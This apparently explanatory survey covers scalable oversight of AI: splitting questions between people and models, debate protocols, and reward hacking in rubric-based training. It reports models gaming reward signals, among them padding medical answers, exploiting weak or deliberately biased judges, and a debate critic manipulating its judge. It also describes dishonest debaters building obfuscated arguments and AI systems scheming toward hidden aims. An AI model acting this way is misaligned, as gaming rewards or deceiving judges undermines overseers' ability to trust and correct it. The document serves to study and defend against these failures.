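Even a well-chosen set of questions can fail if the answers are slightly unreliable. Suppose that each of twenty sub-answers is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%.$$

How much this matters depends on how the answers are combined. If the manufacturer signs only when all twenty clauses look harmless, it will refuse a third of good contracts because of false alarms. A contract with one plainly bad clause gets through only if the model misses that clause and raises no false alarm on the others, which happens about 1.4% of the time.

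When each answer feeds into the next, any error can spoil the result. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports an early test of GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with nested brackets. Working step by step, GPT-3 got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problems still helped, since GPT-3 got only 15%, 4% and 2% right when it answered directly.

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. With three independent judges, the error rate for each sub-question falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the chance that all twenty verdicts are right rises from 67% to 98%.

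Correlated errors change both calculations. If the twenty answers were always right together or wrong together, all of them would be right 98% of the time, so correlation helps when every answer has to be right. But if three judges always make the same mistakes, a vote among them is no more accurate than one judge alone. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, and an opponent with access to that model could keep redrafting a contract until the model approved it.

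Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people and models on questions that matter for overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 means that two judges always fail on the same questions and 0 means that their failures are unrelated. A model and a committee of three people scored 0.41. Adding a person to the vote therefore protects better against shared mistakes than adding a second model, even when the person is no more accurate.

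### Splitting questions between people and current models

That advantage can disappear when a model splits the question for the people meant to check it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts, answer each part and state its confidence. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers into a final one. On questions that were hard for GPT-5-mini, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts, 18 for very difficult exam questions and 10 for facts that one can look up.

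It didn't help people detect deception. Xu and colleagues presume this is because the model split each conversation by subject, which didn't help show whether the AI in it was being deceptive. That is plausible, but all these results rest on few questions. The 18-point gain amounts to about three questions at most, and the three deception tests had only about 30 in total.

Shi and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger set of 3,957 questions, with Gemini splitting them up. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also recognised 84.9% of unsafe plans, down from 89.7%. People agreed with Gemini more often when it was right, but they corrected its mistakes less often, which is the main thing an overseer is needed for.

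The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. But the result is unsurprising given how the method worked in practice. On one of the eight sets of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, and people mostly looked over its work.

Splitting looks more useful when software can check each part. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), one model invents practice tasks for training AI agents to use everyday apps. Rewarding this model for building tasks out of sub-tasks substantially raised the agents' success on the most complex tasks, but made little consistent difference on simple ones. A larger share of the model's steps also contributed to the final task than before, which suggests it wasn't earning the reward by padding tasks with irrelevant steps.

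### Judgements that may need the whole in view

Christiano and colleagues were hopeful that most questions can be split, partly because the split doesn't have to work very well. X can learn something from a team of its copies that does 10% better than a single copy. The copies can work one after another if the parts depend on each other. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of X wouldn't have. Once trained, X also doesn't have to reason in pieces, and may learn to treat a question as a whole.

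The last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because X learns from the team's answers. If no team reads clauses 4 and 17 together, X's training data will contain no example of someone noticing the trap. A split that helps on average can also fail on the questions an opponent prepares.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers an alternative for tasks that are hard to split. It keeps the task whole and divides the supervision among specialists, who can rule out a wrong answer even when they can't tell which one is right. For example, a tax lawyer might reject a contract without understanding its engineering clauses. Two specialists could still both miss a trap that falls between their fields.

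Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) raise the most detailed recent doubts in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Someone must then turn that research into one estimate of the chance that the new system is "scheming", or secretly pursuing a hidden aim. They call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for a good answer and that people's judgement about it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photo is also fuzzy, but it isn't hard to supervise because people do it reliably.

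Errors can go unnoticed here even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, which are roughly the mistakes a clever opponent would make on purpose.

Splitting the task leaves sub-questions such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Experts who know all the facts may still disagree about that, so it is very different from the narrow questions proposed for the SmartVault. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard how often that is true as an open question.

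They also doubt that existing methods, including debates between two models over sub-claims, can combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Suppose that a safe system passes every test, a scheming one passes each test half the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

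Now suppose that all ten tests rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming system would pass all of them if it is. The chance of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5^{10}} \approx 9\%.$$

The researchers could have reported all ten results correctly and still underestimated the danger about ninetyfold by treating the tests as independent.

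As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. The agent would score higher the better another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Fewer pieces of evidence are easier to combine, but if the original research shared a false assumption, the agent could score well by reproducing it.

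They would also test AI agents on forecasting events that depend on each other, since the outcomes eventually show who was right. Researchers could test new ways of splitting questions and recombining the answers by having non-experts use AI to attempt problems that an expert can mark. Another approach is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but checking whether it did requires a way to judge the harder tasks. Finally, they suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team use AI to try to find them. Of these tests, this one is closest to the contract, because someone chooses where to put the errors.

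## Letting two AI systems dispute the sub-questions: debate

The manufacturer in the contract example needed somebody to look for the trap. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which earns its reward by finding fault with the first one's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The basic game has four rules:

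1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

A system can win by exposing one flaw, even if the rest of its opponent's case is sound, so it has a reason to attack the weakest step. The dispute then narrows to a question small enough for the judge to settle. In most later versions, one system (the proposer) defends an answer and the other (the critic) attacks it. After training, the proposer can answer questions without a debate.

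The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

### A debate about a network

Suppose an intruder has broken into a company's network. The defenders have restored the infected machines and replaced the stolen passwords, and the manager wants to know whether the intruder is gone.

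The proposer says yes and gives three reasons: the defenders restored every machine the intruder had used, they replaced every password the intruder could have copied, and the intruder had no other way in. The critic disputes the second reason. The proposer replies that the intruder could have copied 212 passwords and that the defenders replaced them all on 4 May. The critic answers that the backup account's password is older than that. The judge looks up that account in the login server's records, finds that its password last changed in February, and declares the critic the winner.

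The judge had to read only one line, but the critic had to know which one mattered. If it had challenged a password that really was new, the proposer would have won with a wrong answer. The record also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

The critic can also challenge how the proposer split the question. If the proposer had given only the first two reasons, the critic could have pointed out that the intruder might have created a new account. In the contract example, a critic could show the manager clauses 4 and 17 side by side. Debate can therefore fix poor coverage if the critic notices what is missing.

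### What the comparison with complexity classes shows

Irving and colleagues compare debate with complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems H can solve alone form the class P. If an AI system supplies evidence x and H only checks it, the answer to a question q is "yes" when

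$$\exists x\; H(q,x) = 1,$$

and the problems that H can settle this way form the larger class NP. If a critic may reply with a statement y, the condition becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1.$$

In words, the proposer has a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

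For example, suppose the proposer claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many are below 50 and how many are above, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. The critic picks a wrong half, the proposer splits that half again, and after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add up the proposer's counts and check whether that number is prime. For a range of a trillion numbers, 40 splits are enough.

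The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the last question wrong. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But the theorem does show that a judge's limited ability needn't, in principle, limit what the judge can supervise. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the debate for a question n bits long, so doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of bits to inspect.

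### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to know which half is wrong, and a real system might not. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. A debater might, for example, use an ambiguous word and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

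They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. A simple example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number, which is far too hard.

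A debater can build such an argument for any false claim F by picking a statement A that nobody can settle, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those two steps is false. If A is true, it can't imply F, and if A is false, the first step fails. The debater can split each step again in the same way. Seven rounds give 128 steps, exactly one of which is false.

Suppose that a false claim rests on 100 steps, that one of them is false, and that nobody has any idea which. If the critic challenges one step at random, it finds the false one with a probability of

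$$\frac{1}{100},$$

so the dishonest side wins 99 debates out of 100. For an even chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 50 different steps or hold 69 separate debates.

An honest argument might also have 100 steps, and the judge can hardly tell the two apart. If both kinds are equally likely at the start and the one step the judge checks is true, the chance that the argument is honest rises only from 50% to

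$$\frac{1}{1+0.99} \approx 50.3\%.$$

Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail. This shrinks the complexity class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, roughly the claims whose full proof the debaters have time to write out.

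One reader suggested that the honest debater could object that the other side's argument looks suspicious. This might well work for the factoring example, which Barnes and Christiano don't expect to cause trouble in practice. The objection is harder to make in physics, where an expert may distrust an approach from long experience but be unable to justify the distrust to a layperson. However, the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Obfuscation also affects iterated amplification, because a team may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

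### Writing out the whole argument

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution, called doubly efficient debate. The proposer must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic can then review all of it with about as much effort as the proposer spent, and the judge checks only the step the critic picks. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win.

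The burden falls on the debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program and would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. If a claim splits into ten parts and the splitting continues for six levels, the debaters have to write a million steps at the bottom level.

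### Estimating where the flaw might be

Their own protocol keeps the short debates but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The proposer becomes a "prover", and the critic becomes an "estimator" that only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into sub-claims.
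3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities selects one combination, and a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand determines whether the original claim would then be true. This result determines the payments for the round.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with the estimator's probability for it.
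6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Let p be the estimator's probability for the current claim. Let v be 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false". Let s be +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high, and 0 otherwise. The estimator pays the prover an amount proportional to

$$s\,(v - p),$$

and a negative amount means that the prover pays. If the estimator gives a claim 90% but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 40%, the prover can call 90% too high and earn 0.5 on average. The stakes grow each round, so that a prover who has been honest throughout can recover its earlier losses.

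Suppose the prover presents the false claim with 100 steps. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and each step 99%, on the assumption that exactly one step is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from pointing out a contradiction. It can pick a step and call 99% too low, but its average gain is

$$0.99 \cdot 0.01 - 0.01 \cdot 0.99 = 0.$$

The estimator has defeated the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

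But a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true. The prover would then earn only 0.01 for being completely right. To rule this out, the protocol requires honest arguments to be stable. Let z be the true values of the sub-claims, z′ a random set of values that may contain errors, and M the agreed rule. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$$P(z'_i \neq z_i) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(M(z') \neq M(z)\big) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

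A low ρ means that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a claim depends on 100 steps all being correct, ρ is 100, because one error anywhere overturns it. If the claim is instead "most of these 99 studies support the drug", and 66 of them do, then 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. An estimator that denies the claim must give at least one supporting study a 26% chance of being wrong, and the prover can earn 0.26 by picking that study.

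Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with d levels. If the prover can answer every sub-claim and its splits are ρ-stable, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for every strategy the prover might use, some estimator can hold it to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] \le \frac{P(\text{prover is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. Together these results mean that training should produce a prover that answers nearly every question correctly, if it settles where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can't help it. The drawback is that an honest prover also loses if every argument it can find is unstable.

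The theorem has practical limits. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 64 for two sub-claims but about a billion for ten, so each claim can be split into only a few sub-claims. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and the procedure it uses to build one needs the right answers. Nobody has those in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. An early version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors later corrected it.

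### Choosing a sub-claim by its influence

Four of the same researchers later simplified the approach in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which returns to a proposer who states whether each sub-claim is true. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that one. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim.

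To choose the probabilities, the critic gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of at least 0. For every set B of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if the proposer's answers to them were reversed, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1.$$

The smallest total weight that achieves this is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability number ρ. The critic picks sub-claim i with a probability of t_i divided by the total. If the proposer's conclusion is false, the sub-claims it answered wrongly form such a set, so the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over d levels,

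$$P(\text{proposer loses}) \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

These are the figures for a single level:

| Argument | Weight on each sub-claim that matters | ρ | Minimum chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority decides | 1/17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority decides | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The claim needs all 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 1% |

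If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and 191 debates have a 95% chance. Checking everything would require judging 99³ sub-claims, or almost a million.

An honest proposer can win only if it can find a suitable split and answer every sub-claim, and if each split has a sensitivity of at most ρ. People must also be able to tell that the agreed rule connects the sub-claims to the claim. The critic needs to understand the argument's structure, but doesn't need to know which answers are false.

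The new protocol handles the same problems as the prover-estimator protocol, but its guarantee holds for every individual question. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the prover-estimator protocol the estimator's best strategy depended on the prover's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. If an argument has 100 separate steps that are all necessary, a checker has to ask about at least 90 of them to be right 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about fragile arguments was therefore justified, at least within this model. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the critic's own ability to solve problems, but nobody has shown how.

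Many security claims are fragile in this way. "The intruder is gone" is true only if every machine is clean. If one machine in a network of 100 is still infected, a critic with no evidence about which one has a 1% chance of picking it. A plan that also blocks all outgoing traffic may be easier to defend in a debate, because the claim "no more data can leave" is false only if the block fails, and the critic can challenge the block directly. This claim is weaker than "the intruder is gone", but the judge can check it.

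For mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the proofs and using debate for less exact claims.

### Winning and being right

A debater can win by persuading the judge of something false. In the theorems, the debater who is right wins, because the judge is always right about the last question and each debater does whatever it can to win. But people are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well.

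The scoring can also reward a false claim. Suppose that a statement has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average scores are then

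$$0.98\ln 0.98 + 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx -0.10$$

for the honest debater and

$$0.98\ln 0.9999 + 0.02\ln 0.0001 \approx -0.18$$

for the dishonest one. Honesty now pays better, provided that training maximises the average score and not the number of wins.

A critic also needs a reason to keep checking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that can gain Ω by giving a persuasive wrong answer and an "auditor" that pays a cost for each check. Let D be the difference between the solver's reward for a good answer and its reward when the auditor catches a bad one. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with a probability of

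$$\frac{\Omega}{D}.$$

Doubling D halves the amount of checking but doesn't change how often the solver gives good answers, which depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. This equilibrium is not generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. They report that this reduced made-up content in a small model's programming answers by up to 52%.

### Experiments with judges

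Irving and colleagues ran a first experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest program won 85.2% of the debates.

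The liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The programs also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves. This gave the honest side a big advantage that it often lacks in debates conducted in words.

Results with language models have been mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes promising earlier work with human debaters and with models that hadn't been trained to debate. It also describes a 2023 attempt to train models to debate, which didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. The paper claims to be the first to show a significant improvement from such training.

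Debate may need a fairly capable judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for an answer, on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. One pair above that level was Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since a one-sided adviser can mislead a judge who would have done better alone.

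*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tests debate without training, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that most persuades the judge. Choosing the best of ten already raised accuracy by 20 to 40%. In some cases the arguments began to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and more rounds of debate reduced this. Within the margin of error, optimising both sides worked no better than optimising only the proposer against a fixed critic, so the benefit in these tests seems to have come from having a critic, not from the two sides improving against each other.

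In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the prover-estimator protocol in practice by using it to train language models on questions about long texts, where they could verify the answers. Although they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

The clearest evidence that debate can reduce reward hacking comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind. They trained language models on competition mathematics, with another language model as the judge. When the judge graded solutions alone, its scores kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. With a debating critic added, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy when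 training used the right answers.

The critic was free to lie, because the researchers keep only the proposer's first answer after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare it to a highly motivated defence lawyer. It pointed out specific mistakes, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the "catastrophic" flaw. In early tests with no limit on the length of its visible text, the critic manipulated the judge so successfully that accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore capped the length, though they acknowledge that this may also keep out substantive criticism. They could detect the collapse because they knew the right answers to the mathematics problems. For tasks where nobody knows the answers, they suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth.

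## Training language models on rubrics

Medical advice and essays, unlike mathematics problems, rarely have a single right answer to check against. Developers who train language models on such tasks often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks become the reward.

Most research on training language models on rubrics involves no opposing player. Training itself tests the criteria, because it reinforces any output that scores well, even if the score is undeserved. In an adversarial task, an opponent would test them too.

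### From marks to a reward

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge marks them all. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Some rubrics also list faults, and in one version of the formula, an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

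Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and two answers get these marks on an invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges immediate medical care if the baby is under three months old | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Says to keep offering milk | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
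| Avoids jargon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **7/13 ≈ 0.54** | **8/13 ≈ 0.62** |

Answer B scores higher although it leaves out the advice that matters most.

A language model often writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls. Its instructions define a criterion as essential if "omission invalidates the response". A weighted sum can't express that, because a response that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's weight.

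*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective criteria that each cover one aspect of quality, because rewarding a response that doesn't deserve it often harms training more than failing to reward one that does. Even so, in early experiments the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

### What rubrics gain over a single overall score

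A judge that gives one overall score doesn't have to explain what it rewards, and such judges tend to favour long or stylish answers. With a rubric, a developer can see which criteria an answer met, dispute a mark and rewrite a bad criterion. Rubrics can also add information when a question has a right answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. Another group found that combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than either alone.

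Ordinary rubric training can also produce large gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), it raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and Qwen3-8B's from 44.0 to 50.4. The gains were clearest in writing, where two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained 4B model in nearly every comparison that had a clear winner.

Several of these benchmarks use rubrics themselves, so they may share some of the training rubrics' flaws. On two that don't, the 4B model had mixed results, improving from 41.1 to 44.7 on difficult science questions but falling from 65.2 to 62.6 on a medical exam. These figures compare rubric training with no training, so they don't show that rubric training works better than training on a single overall score.

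### When the judge is wrong

An answer can score higher on a rubric than it deserves, either because the judge marks unmet criteria as met or because the rubric rewards bad answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two problems.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from differences in marking. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

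Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

N is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and each is 0 otherwise. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

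The starting level of 39% doesn't show deliberate exploitation, because a judge making random errors will newly credit some unmet criteria even if the model never changes. These errors also make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows, which could explain some of the rise. But random errors wouldn't make the weak judge's score keep climbing after the panel's score levelled off.

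Results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, support the same conclusion. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit even though the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

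Panels of advanced models are expensive, so the researchers also propose a warning sign that doesn't need one. They have the model write ten answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's own score showed no sign that training should stop. This check can't reveal a bad rubric, since it compares the model's answers with ones written to satisfy that rubric.

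### When the rubric is wrong

To look for flaws in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained by the stronger judge on medical questions. When panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

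| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. But even without the rubric, the judges were told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction is sensible, but it led the judges to look for the weakness the researchers suspected.

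*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with other models and a different prompt, which also mentioned unnecessary length. In medicine, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner. In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained model, and the other usually preferred the untrained one. The reversal therefore seems fairly solid for medical advice, but rubric training doesn't always produce it.

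### Why criteria of presence are easy to satisfy

Most criteria in these rubrics reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that this kind accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of something, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", accounted for 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but not every way it might mislead.

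A model can usually meet more criteria of presence by writing more. Once an answer has earned a mark for listing three symptoms, adding another paragraph won't take that mark away. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of presence and one that forbids false statements, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer that covers five of the nine topics scores 6/10, while a long answer that covers all nine but gives a wrong dose scores 9/10. Further false statements don't lower the score, because the answer has already lost the mark for accuracy.

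In general, suppose an extra sentence has a chance a of meeting a new criterion of presence with weight w_p, and a chance b of breaking a criterion of absence with weight w_a. Adding it raises the expected reward whenever

$$a\,w_p > b\,w_a.$$

If meeting a criterion has a weight of 9 and introducing an error has a weight of 1, adding a sentence raises the expected score even if it is eight times as likely to introduce an error as to meet a criterion.

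As expected, the model's answers grew after training from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

Answers that met more of the presence criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing the balance of criteria would reduce the number of false claims.

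In one experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and having the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Giving the judge a known bias

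Normally nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses in advance, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

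where J_clean is an ordinary judge's score and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing and praise for the answer itself. The researchers set α to 0.5, a large bonus given that they counted a clean score above 0.5 as success.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical conversations and on instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

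| Task | What the biased judge liked | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

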